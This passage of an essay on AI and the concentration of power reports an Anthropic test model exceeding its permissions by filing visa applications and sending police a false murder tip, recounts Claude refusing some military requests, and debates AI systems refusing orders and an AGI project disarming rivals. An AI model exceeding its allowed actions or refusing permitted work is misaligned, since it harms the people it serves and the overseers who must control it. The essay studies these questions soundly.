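Hammond also expects AI to spread much faster through private organisations than through government. The internet helped protesters overthrow governments during the Arab Spring of 2011, and he thinks widely available AI threatens governments much more.

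Open-weight models that lag the leaders by only a few months fit this prediction fairly well. The lie detector supports it less, because a government can often buy or demand what private companies collect. For example, American agencies have bought phone-location data from brokers without a warrant. A constitution that shifts surveillance to private companies may therefore protect people less than Hammond's argument assumes.

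A weaker state would not necessarily leave people freer. Hammond contrasts Switzerland, which is both decentralised and orderly, with Afghanistan, where clans and difficult terrain have kept the state weak and violence common. He also expects that governments that see AI as a threat to their sovereignty will be tempted to impose a totalitarian clampdown. If so, a state that had lost control of armed or wealthy groups might take much more power than it had before, with the support of people those groups had frightened.

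### Complete enforcement

Governments have only ever had enough staff to detect some offences. Kolt argues that AI agents could for the first time make possible "perfect enforcement", in which the state finds and punishes even the smallest breach of the law.

Bullock and colleagues give a small example from traffic law. Tesla trained its self-driving software on the behaviour of human drivers, so it learned to roll slowly through stop signs at empty junctions. In 2022 the American road safety regulator secured a recall because of this, although people do the same thing constantly and the police usually ignore it. Suppose a driver rolls through 300 stop signs a year, the police notice one in a thousand, and the fine is $200. The first line below gives the driver's expected fines for the year, and the second gives them under complete enforcement:

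300 × 0.001 × $200 = $60

300 × $200 = $60,000

Legislators who set the fine at $200 probably assumed that the police would miss nearly every offence. Complete enforcement of the same law would ruin many drivers, and an official who could cancel their fines would have a hold over nearly all of them.

Incomplete enforcement also gives people a chance to discover that a law is bad. American states began to legalise recreational cannabis in 2012, after millions of people had used it illegally and their neighbours had seen the results. Kolt argues that complete enforcement could obstruct reform, because people might be punished before they could make their case against a law. Complete enforcement could also make resistance to unjust laws impossible. The Fugitive Slave Act of 1850 required Americans to help return people who had escaped from slavery, but some of those who had escaped stayed free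 because northern neighbours hid them.

Bullock and colleagues see a possible benefit in automatic enforcement, which would expose badly written laws and might force legislators to fix them. Legislators would probably fix a bad law about stop signs, because they drive too. They seem much less likely to fix a law that burdens only an unpopular minority, or one from which the people in charge can exempt themselves.

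The people who control the enforcing systems would have unusual power. Kolt has in mind both governments that want to silence dissent and AI companies, which could direct their agents to enforce or ignore particular laws to suit their business. A government that detected every violation could accurately charge almost everyone, so it could choose whom to prosecute, as Russia did when it pursued Yukos and spared Sibneft. Even an honest court would offer these defendants little protection, because they would have broken the law.

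AI systems might also keep changing the rules. Kolt argues that rules that adapt in real time would not be general or public enough to count as law, and that a state enforcing them would be exercising arbitrary power. A state that governed this way could be extremely capable without being an impartial legal state.

### The workable range with AI

AI could make an enforcer too strong to stop even if the enforcer's own strength didn't change. Surveillance makes it harder for the holders of power to act together, because the police can arrest the first few organisers and the others then have less reason to expect help. In the earlier example of ten equal holders, if the share of their power that they can combine falls from 0.5 to 0.2, the workable range for the enforcer's strength shrinks from 10–50 to 10–20. The holders could no longer stop an enforcer with a strength of 30, which they could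 have stopped before.

AI in other hands could widen the range again, partly by helping people agree that the ruler has broken a rule. A union with a good AI system could read a thousand pages of new regulations overnight and tell its members, in their own languages, which rights they were about to lose. A legislature could examine a ministry's spending as closely as the ministry does. A court could check all of an agency's decisions for bias, instead of only those that somebody appeals.

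Courts and legislatures could also control part of the enforcer's equipment. If a surveillance system works only with a judge's permission, the government can't count on using it against everyone at once. The table extends this example with invented numbers.

| Situation | Strength the enforcer can use | Most the holders can combine | Can they stop it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before AI | 30 | 50 | Yes |
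| Surveillance makes it harder to organise | 30 | 20 | No |
| Citizens get AI tools of their own | 30 | 40 | Yes |
| The enforcer adds AI agents | 45 | 40 | No |
| A court controls 10 of the enforcer's 45 | 35 | 40 | Yes |

The result changes with every row, as Acemoglu and Robinson's Red Queen effect would suggest. Citizens can be at least as well equipped as last year and still lose the ability to stop the state.

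The citizens' tools also have to be independent of the government. If the union's AI runs on a company's servers, officials may be able to make the company switch it off or hand over members' messages. An open-weight model on the union's own computers would be safer from this, but a family with a private army could use an open-weight model too.

### The Pentagon and Anthropic

In 2026 American courts had to decide whether the government could treat a company's limits on its AI as a security risk. The Defense Department (now calling itself the Department of War) had begun using Anthropic's Claude models in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. That September it insisted that the policy allow "all lawful uses". According to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*, Anthropic says it then agreed to drop every restriction except those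 on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare.

The company argued that current models are not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a human, and that AI surveillance could threaten Americans' privacy. Officials had practical complaints too, according to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), a commentary sympathetic to the department. Claude had refused some requests involving threat assessments and classified documents, and the two sides had disagreed over a sensitive military operation abroad. Officials said commanders could not be certain the model would perform a lawful task when they needed it.

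The department also says Anthropic's limits are much broader than the company says they are. In November Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, said on CNBC that Anthropic's terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes him asking who is in the department's supply chain "besides weapons developers".

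On March 4, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated Anthropic a supply chain risk under two laws. The label more typically goes to companies suspected of ties to adversarial governments, as Croxton (2026) notes in *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'*. It barred defence contractors from using Claude in their work for the Defense Department. CNBC reported that the military still used Claude to support operations in the Iran war after the talks with Anthropic collapsed. In September the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work off Anthropic's models by October, as Vincent (2026) reported in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*.

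Anthropic challenged the two designations in different courts. In August, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco struck down one and found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against the company for its criticism. Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* quotes her finding that officials had no "articulable basis to believe that Anthropic would actually sabotage its model".

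On September 25 the federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other designation by two votes to one. The law it applied covers any person who could disrupt or manipulate the technology, while the law in Lin's case focuses on adversaries who might sabotage government systems. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the department reasonably feared Anthropic might design Claude not to perform tasks that the department considered authorised and necessary. ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reports that the majority had no reason to doubt the company's "noble intentions" but held that the law depends "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". The ruling does not bar the rest of the federal government from using Claude.

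The evidence of danger was not very strong. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military's version of Claude after deployment. The majority thought it was enough that the company had trained the model and could in theory send updates. It also relied on the earlier refusals, although Anthropic had since resolved them. In dissent, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson wrote that the law doesn't treat "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as this kind of risk.

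Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case on October 13. It argued in its petition that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). It also objected that Hegseth skipped the notice and the chance to respond that Congress required, a failure the majority had considered harmless. The government replied that the case raises no legal question of broad importance (Foretek, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*, 2026). Morse, in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026), thinks a rehearing is likely because the full court has reversed panel rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018.

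Anthropic's supporters can compare the company to the civil servants who refused to work for Kapp. If AI systems are to do the work of soldiers and clerks, somebody must be able to refuse on their behalf, and the company that trains them is well placed to do so. The department asked only for lawful uses, but the executive's own lawyers usually decide first what is lawful, and in military matters they often decide in secret. Lin's finding of retaliation strengthens this reading because it suggests the government wanted to punish a critic as well as buy reliable software.

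The department's supporters see Anthropic, an unelected company, overriding an elected government. Congress can ban autonomous weapons if the public wants that. A company that can withhold AI from the army for good reasons could also do so for bad ones, perhaps to stop the government from breaking it up. Foretek (2026) reports in *'America First' Think Tank Backs Pentagon In Anthropic Fight* that a think tank allied with Trump has cited Anthropic's own warnings about the dangers of advanced AI in support of the department.

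Both readings exaggerate the company's power. The department was already deploying other advanced models adapted for military use, so Anthropic could not stop or overrule it. If every capable developer had joined the refusal, it would have checked the department's power, but the objection that unelected companies were governing the army would then have been much stronger. In Weingast's terms, each rival had a reason to take the contract rather than join the refusal.

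An AI company's refusal is also easier to overcome than the refusals that defeated Kapp. Thousands of officials decided separately not to obey him, and he would have had to persuade or replace them one at a time. Anthropic's managers set the limits for every copy of Claude, so the government only has to persuade Anthropic or switch to another company.

The designation went further than a decision to buy elsewhere, because it also limited the AI that contractors could use in their work for the department. Anthropic says it has lost billions of dollars in business as a result, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. But the company had many other customers, and on November 19 it raised $81.3 billion by listing its shares. A supplier that sold mainly to the department could hardly have afforded to refuse it.

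## Laws and designs for dispersing AI power, 2025 to today

A law that limits the power of AI companies could protect or end the independence that let Anthropic refuse the Pentagon, depending on what the law gives the government. Officials might get only information, or they might also get a veto over new models, a stake in the companies or a large new source of money. We therefore need to know what the state gains from a law as well as how much private power the law disperses.

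The rules adopted so far disperse very little power. None of them makes a frontier developer sell a business or share its models with a rival. They differ more in which powers they give the state and who can overrule it than in how much power they disperse.

| Instrument | What the state gets | Who can review its decisions |
|---|---|---|
| European Union: AI Act | Information, and a veto over models already on sale | EU courts |
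| California's SB 813 and AB 1405, Illinois's SB 315 | The findings of private certifiers and auditors | State courts |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Promises that agencies may later enforce | Courts, but only if an agency sues |
| Super Intelligence Force | Reports of incidents | The president |
| FTC probe of Anthropic and OpenAI | Documents and testimony | Federal courts |

### Rules and promises

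The European Union has gone furthest. Its AI Act has covered general-purpose models, the kind behind chatbots, since August 2025, and the European Commission has been able to enforce those rules since August 2, 2026. The strictest duties apply to models whose training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. Their developers must test them for serious risks, reduce those risks and report serious incidents. The Commission can demand documents, test a model itself and order a company to withdraw it from the European market. It can also fine a company up to 3 percent of its worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher, though EU judges can cancel or change the fine.

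Under the EU's AI Act, a company doesn't need the Commission's permission before it releases a model. Delay therefore hurts the regulator, who has to build a case while the model is on sale. Under a licensing system, the company would lose money every week officials took to decide. The act also spares many open-weight developers some paperwork, which helps dispersal slightly. But large companies can bear the cost of compliance more easily than small ones, as Peltzman argued about drug testing.

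The American states rely more on private organisations to check AI models. As introduced in 2025, California's SB 813 would let the attorney general license private organisations to certify models, and a certified developer would get some protection from lawsuits over injuries. AB 1405 has auditors enrol with the state, and Illinois's SB 315 relies on outside audits. These arrangements let a state learn about models without hiring many experts. But anyone injured by a product can sue, so civil liability already spreads enforcement among millions of people and the juries who hear their cases. A certificate that blocks such suits moves part of that power to a few licensed bodies.

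The federal government has mostly asked AI companies for promises. On September 29, 2026, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and xAI. NPR's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development* (2026) quotes him as seeing "tremendous self-policing". *What's In A Name?* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Arnold & Porter, describes the accord's four layers of control. A company monitors its models for dangerous abilities and behaviour, an internal team checks the monitoring, an outside auditor checks it again, and independent board members oversee them all. According to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), the companies agreed on December 3 to have the internal team and the auditor in place by the end of the month, and to aim for a first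 board review by January 31, 2027.

The accord is voluntary, but breaking it could be illegal. Arnold & Porter point out that a regulator could treat a broken public commitment as a deceptive practice, and that the Securities and Exchange Commission might act against a listed company for misleading investors. Anthropic has been listed since November. Signing therefore gives agencies a new reason to sue and lets them choose which of the six signatories to pursue. A statute would also leave them some choice, but it would define the offence.

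### The Super Intelligence Force

On October 4, Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force that reports to him and his chief of staff. El Cronista's *What is Trump’s ‘Super Intelligence Force’?* notes that his announcement did not indicate what authority it would have. Its leaders claimed some authority five days later, after Anthropic disclosed that a test model had submitted twenty visa applications through a State Department web form. Police in Philadelphia said that an Anthropic model had also sent them a false tip about a murder. The Force declared that immediate reporting of such incidents was "not optional" for any AI company. But Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*, found no explanation of how it would enforce this or what the penalties would be.

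The government has good reason to want these reports, but demanding them without a statute falls far short of the impartial legal state. A company can't know in advance which incidents it must report or by when, and it has no decision to appeal until an agency acts against it.

The Force still matters because its leaders hold other powerful posts. Jay Clayton, the chair, is the director of national intelligence, and Andrew Ferguson chairs the FTC. According to *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026), Emil Michael, the Pentagon official who publicly defended the supply-chain label on Anthropic, will build the system through which companies report breaches. Anthropic would then be reporting its own failures to a senior official of a department it is fighting in court. The Force adopted its charter on October 15 and has 120 days, until February 12, 2027, to settle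 how the government should handle AI. It didn't discuss any new laws at its first meeting.

The day before that meeting, the FTC sent Anthropic and OpenAI document demands of more than 50 pages each. Curi (2026), in *Scoop*, reports that the agency is looking into possible violations of consumer protection law and plans to make executives testify. A judge can review these demands, because the FTC needs a court order to enforce them. But since the Slaughter ruling, the president can dismiss the commissioners who decide whom to investigate. Both companies had disclosed serious incidents, which is reason enough to start with them. If a company closer to the president has similar incidents and gets no demand, the comparison with Yukos and Sibneft will be harder to dismiss.

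The Justice Department announced its own task force in November. *The Implications Of DOJ's New Super Intelligence Task Force*, by the law firm Bracewell, explains that prosecutors may have to notify the task force before opening an AI investigation and again before settling one. The associate attorney general, who already oversees antitrust, helps lead it. The arrangement should keep offices from duplicating each other's work, but it also lets a few political appointees see, and possibly stop, any federal case against an AI company.

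None of these measures creates a veto over new models. On November 30, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked Congress to create one. According to InfoCom's *Ο επικεφαλής της Anthropic προτείνει όρια στην εκπαίδευση μοντέλων* (2026), a Greek news report, he proposed mandatory tests by government agencies or licensed outside testers, and a power to block training or release when a model's abilities exceed its safeguards. Companies would remain liable for harm they caused even if they followed the rules, so Amodei's plan would keep the dispersed enforcement that SB 813 might weaken.

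Amodei also wants developers to wait 60 to 90 days before using a highly capable model to improve later ones. This might disperse power as well as reduce danger. If AI systems start to build better ones, as Hadshar fears, a leader that waits 90 days gives its competitors three months to narrow the gap, and in May 2026 open models were only about four months behind. But competitors above the capability threshold would have to wait too, so most of the benefit would go to smaller or foreign developers. Stigler's argument may also apply here, since a leading company is asking for rules that a newcomer might struggle to meet. Anthropic's plan to wait 14 days itself is some evidence of sincerity, though that is much shorter than the wait Amodei proposes.

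### What an index of concentration misses

Competition authorities often measure concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index. They square each company's market share, in percent, and add up the results. A market with one company scores 100², or 10,000. Suppose four AI developers have shares of 50, 30, 10 and 10:

50² + 30² + 10² + 10² = 3,600

If a court splits the largest in half, the index falls:

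25² + 25² + 30² + 10² + 10² = 2,350

If the government instead nationalises the two largest and runs them as one body, the index rises:

80² + 10² + 10² = 6,600

Dividing 10,000 by the index gives the number of equal companies that would produce the same score. The market starts at the equivalent of 2.8 equal companies. The split raises this to 4.3, and nationalisation lowers it to 1.5. Under the American merger guidelines of 2023, any market with an index above 1,800 is highly concentrated, so this market would still be highly concentrated after the split.

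Suppose that after the split, every model needs a license from a new agency before its release. The companies' shares don't change, so the index stays at 2,350.

| Situation | Index | Who can stop a new model |
|---|---|---|
| Four developers | 3,600 | Its developer |
| The largest split in half | 2,350 | Its developer |
| The two largest nationalised as one | 6,600 | Its developer, which is the state for 80% of the market |
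| The largest split, and an agency licenses every model | 2,350 | Its developer or the agency |

The last arrangement is as dispersed as the second by the index, but a single body can now stop all five companies. If we calculated the same index for the power to approve models, it would be 10,000, the maximum.

The index can also miss private power. Marciniak (2026), in *The Concentration of Artificial Intelligence in Big Tech*, points out that several models may all depend on the same cloud provider or chip supplier. If our five developers rent their computers from two companies with shares of 60 and 40, the index for computing is 60² + 40², or 5,200, more than twice the index for models. Marciniak thinks private control is most dangerous when people need a service, can't easily replace the provider, can't see how it makes decisions and can't effectively challenge them. A secretive licensing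 agency would meet those conditions at least as well, since a company can't replace its government the way it can change cloud providers.

### Separating the layers

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of large technology companies, wants to separate the layers of the AI industry. Its *Promote a Sharp-Edged Competition Toolkit to De-Rig the AI Market* suggests keeping cloud companies out of the market for AI models, or making technology companies sell their cloud businesses. Other options would bar chip designers from investing in AI developers and technology companies from owning energy companies.

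Separating Google's models from its cloud wouldn't change the concentration index in either market, because market shares would stay the same. The case for separation is that a cloud company with its own model has a reason to give rival developers worse terms or make them wait for scarce chips. Without a model, it would want as many developers as possible to succeed.

Separation could also leave fewer developers. Amazon and Nvidia helped to fund OpenAI in February 2026, and Google pays for its own models out of its other profits. A ban on such links might remove one of the few sources of money large enough to keep several companies building the most advanced models. The state would gain little permanent power, but it would have to enforce the separation between layers. In 1906, Congress forbade railways to carry most goods that they produced themselves, mainly to get them out of coal mining.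 Three years later, the Supreme Court let a railway carry coal from a company in which it only held shares. AI companies would probably look for similar loopholes, such as long contracts that give a cloud provider most of the control an owner would have.

### Federations and public computers

*The Digital Gorilla* (Parra-Orlandoni, Schnyder and Mallet, 2026) argues that laws fail because they treat advanced AI as a product or a piece of infrastructure. It would count some AI systems as a fourth actor in society, alongside the people, the state and enterprises, because they now make decisions and coordinate behaviour on a scale we associate with institutions. It does not claim that these systems are persons. The paper tracks five kinds of power (economic, epistemic, narrative, authoritative and physical) and proposes a federal system in which the four actors check one another.

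This proposal covers some of what a market index leaves out. A model that advised half a country's judges would have great influence over the law even if it brought in little revenue. But one actor can restrain another only if it is fairly independent, and a company can retrain its AI system overnight. Counting the company and its system as separate actors could make power look more dispersed than it is, as Venice's separate councils did. The proposal also depends on liberal institutions that already work, as Parra-Orlandoni and colleagues acknowledge.

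The political scientist Allison Stanger has a more concrete plan for a federation. In *The AI stack's architecture is a constitution. It's being written without us* (2026), she wants local institutions such as public libraries to run small AI systems for their communities. A county historical society might have one that answers questions from its archive and cites the box and folder. The system's charter would expire after three years unless the board renewed it. People could also take their history with an AI system to another provider, as they can keep a phone number when they switch carriers. They would have to prove their identity only to use the most dangerous abilities.

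The right to leave is probably the most useful part. It makes refusing a provider's terms easier, and the state needs little more than a common format to enforce it. The libraries would disperse less power than they seem to if they all ran models from the same two or three developers. Cost is a smaller obstacle. Stanger estimates that a first group of 100 to 150 institutions would need $1 billion to $1.5 billion over three years, and a full federal system $50 billion to $75 billion over five. The top of that last range is about $15 billion a year, or roughly 2 percent of the industry's annual infrastructure spending.

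Governments can also provide computing power themselves. The US National Science Foundation has piloted a shared research service since January 2024, and a 2025 California law, SB 53, set up a group to plan a public cluster called CalCompute. Neither is likely to produce a frontier model, but Marciniak argues that researchers need enough computing power to test companies' claims without depending on those companies. Stanger warns that leading universities increasingly rely on AI developers for computing power.

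Researchers who used a public computer for AI would depend on the government that controlled it. In 2025 the Trump administration froze more than $2 billion of Harvard's research funding in a dispute over how the university was run. A federal judge ruled the freeze unlawful that September, but by then the university had gone months without the money. Officials who control a public computer could cut off a critic in the same way. Choosing users by lottery among qualified applicants would give officials less opportunity to do this, though someone would still have to decide who was qualified.

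### Taxing or sharing the capital

Even a competitive AI industry might leave most people with very little power if machines did most of the work. In *Capital in the 22nd Century* (December 2025), the economist Philip Trammell and the podcast host Dwarkesh Patel argue that full automation would remove a limit on inequality. Machines have always needed workers, so if owners invest their savings in more machines while the number of workers stays the same, each extra machine adds less output, returns fall and wages rise. But if machines could do all the work, extra machines wouldn't need extra workers, and returns needn't fall. Whoever starts with the most capital and saves the most could then own an ever larger share of everything.

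Suppose one family's wealth grows by 10 percent a year and total wealth by 8 percent. After 50 years its share has multiplied by:

(1.10 ÷ 1.08)⁵⁰ ≈ 2.5

A yearly wealth tax at rate t would hold the share constant if:

1.10 × (1 − t) = 1.08, so t ≈ 1.8 percent

A modest tax would therefore be enough in this example, as long as the family couldn't avoid it. Trammell and Patel want a global progressive tax on capital, since owners could otherwise move their capital to a country without one. But governments would have to act as a single collector to enforce it, and that collector would be Hobbes's sovereign on a larger scale.

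Ben Thompson, who writes the technology newsletter *Stratechery*, replied that people will keep wanting things from other people, so human work should keep some value. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, doubted the assumptions that people would still control such powerful systems and that property rights would survive. His objection matters most for dispersing power, because owning the shares would protect nobody if a state or an AI system could take them.

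A shared ownership fund would take part of each company's stock and pay the dividends to citizens. This would spread income, but whoever runs the fund would control the votes. In August 2025 the US government acquired about a tenth of the chip maker Intel. It took no board seat and agreed to vote with the board on most matters, so a public stake can be fairly passive. Yet two weeks earlier, Trump had publicly demanded that Intel's chief executive resign. Giving the shares directly to citizens, as a property-owning democracy might, would keep the votes away from officials, but many citizens would probably sell, as Japan's small shareholders did after the occupation broke up the zaibatsu.

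### One project or several

A few writers have considered the opposite of dispersal, a single state-led project to build AGI. *AGI and World Government* (2026), a note from Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, starts from the possibility that the first such project could get so far ahead that it effectively governed the world. The project's board would decide what its AI systems obeyed. If those systems quickly designed much better ones, the project might be able to disarm other countries or stop them from building similar systems.

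Forethought argues that a company is the developer least likely to reach this position, because its government is stronger and can watch it or take it over. The note nevertheless argues against keeping the project private, partly because company boards were never designed to hold political power, and partly because a government would intervene anyway, possibly in haste. But if the project merges with the government, the government can no longer act as a stronger check from outside.

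Forethought's answer in the note is for several democracies to own the project. If one member became authoritarian, the others could oppose it, and members that made essential chips or chip-making machines could withhold them. Each country would have a fixed number of votes, based roughly on its size, because under one vote per person a country could gain power by creating millions of digital citizens. The arrangement would be temporary, and outsiders would get a share of the benefits and assurances about their sovereignty. Forethought holds these views weakly and doesn't claim that such a project would be best overall.

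Hadshar and Tom Davidson, writing for the same group in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), had tentatively opposed a single project. They were unsure whether centralising would slow the race with China or make models harder to steal. They objected mainly that it would concentrate power, since the project would have no domestic rival and would probably have close ties to the armed forces. Opposing a single project seems the safer starting point, because merging would eliminate independent developers immediately, while the case for it depends on a very rapid jump in AI's abilities that may not happen. If such a jump did seem close, a project run by several governments would be better than one run by a single government, provided each could stop the others in practice.

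### Restraining the enforcer

Almost every proposal here gives somebody new authority, so the safeguards on that authority matter as much as the proposals themselves. One safeguard is to publish the conditions under which the state can act. The EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations is public, so a company can work out for itself whether it is above the threshold. By contrast, an executive order of June 2, 2026, set up a voluntary scheme under which developers give the government up to 30 days of early access to models that the National Security Agency selects. Stanger criticises the scheme because the selection tests are classified and the detailed framework went privately to a handful of companies.

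Secrecy has a practical defence, since companies could train their models to do well on published tests, and a test of hacking ability might teach hackers something. Published numbers also go out of date. If the eight-monthly halving of costs that Goldstein and Salib cite came entirely from better methods, then 32 months after the EU chose its number, a developer could match a model at the threshold with a sixteenth of the computing:

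10²⁵ ÷ 2⁴ ≈ 6 × 10²³ operations

The Commission can also designate models below the threshold as risky. This fixes the problem but gives officials back some of the discretion that the published threshold removed.

Court review tends to come too late. After seven years, Google still didn't know whether it would have to pay one European fine, and an AI company that a regulator blocked for even one year might never catch up. Judges also defer to officials on national security, as the Washington appeals court did over Anthropic's label. A law could make any block lapse after 30 days unless a judge confirmed it, so that delay would hurt the agency instead of the company. The judge would need independent experts, because otherwise the agency's experts would decide the case.

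Legislators can also set an expiry date for the powers themselves, but the emergency that justified them rarely seems to be over by then. The Patriot Act of 2001 set several surveillance powers to expire at the end of 2005, but Congress made most of them permanent and kept extending others until 2020. Harrington's Archon likewise got his army for three years, or longer if the dissent continued. Intelsat, the satellite organisation that Forethought offers as a model, is a more encouraging case. It began in 1964 under interim rules that gave the American member most of the votes, and permanent rules ended that majority in 1973. But the other members could have built their own satellites, and the United States couldn't have used Intelsat to stop them. Countries that had fallen far behind an AGI project would have much less bargaining power.

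Dividing enforcement among several agencies works only if they can disagree. The leaders of the FTC, the Pentagon and the intelligence agencies sit together on the Super Intelligence Force, and the president can dismiss them all. State attorneys general are more independent because the president can't fire them. Curi reports that a group of them sued OpenAI over the safety of its chatbot on the day the FTC sent its demands. Amodei wants federal law to set a minimum and let states go further. The federal government may not want states to have that much independence, since the Justice Department's task force has absorbed a group that the department set up in January 2026 to challenge state AI laws. Fifty sets of rules would also be hardest on small developers.

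Outside auditors tend to please whoever pays them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, about $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that hid Enron's debts. The signatories of the White House accord will choose their own auditors. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind has proposed an industry-funded standards body to test models before release, but Stanger doubts that a company will submit to an overseer it can ignore. She cites Facebook's Oversight Board, which had more than $200 million in funding. Mark Zuckerberg rewrote the platform's speech rules in January 2025 without consulting the board.

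There is decent evidence that auditors report more honestly when the way they are chosen, paid and checked changes. In the Indian state of Gujarat, the economists Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan ran an experiment with auditors who measured factories' pollution. Normally each factory hired its own auditor, and suspiciously many readings fell just below the legal limit. In the experiment, auditors were assigned to factories at random, were paid from a common fund and knew that others would check some of their readings. They reported more honestly, and the factories polluted less. AI audits could use the same method, though few people can test a frontier model and many of them have worked for the AI companies. If a ministry controlled the fund, the auditors might try to please the ministry.

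In *Law-Following AI* (2025), Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan, Janna Tay and Christoph Winter propose that developers train AI agents to obey the law even when instructed to break it, especially agents that governments use. They worry about "AI henchmen", agents that are loyal to their user and will break the law for him. If a president told a law-following agent to help him cancel an election, it would refuse, as a conscientious official would. This could restore some of the protection that people lose when AI replaces soldiers and clerks.

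A law-following AI system would not protect people from orders that are cruel but legal. In 1850, such a system would have returned people who had escaped from slavery. A government could also replace the system with a more obedient one unless the law forbade the replacement and outsiders could check for it.

The hardest cases arise when people disagree about what the law is. When Kapp claimed to be Germany's chancellor, anyone who received his orders had to decide which government was lawful. An AI system would have to decide too, and Kapp's own lawyers might be advising it. Having different ministries use models from different developers would make a single wrong answer less dangerous, but only if the developers had trained them separately and Kapp could not change the models' instructions.
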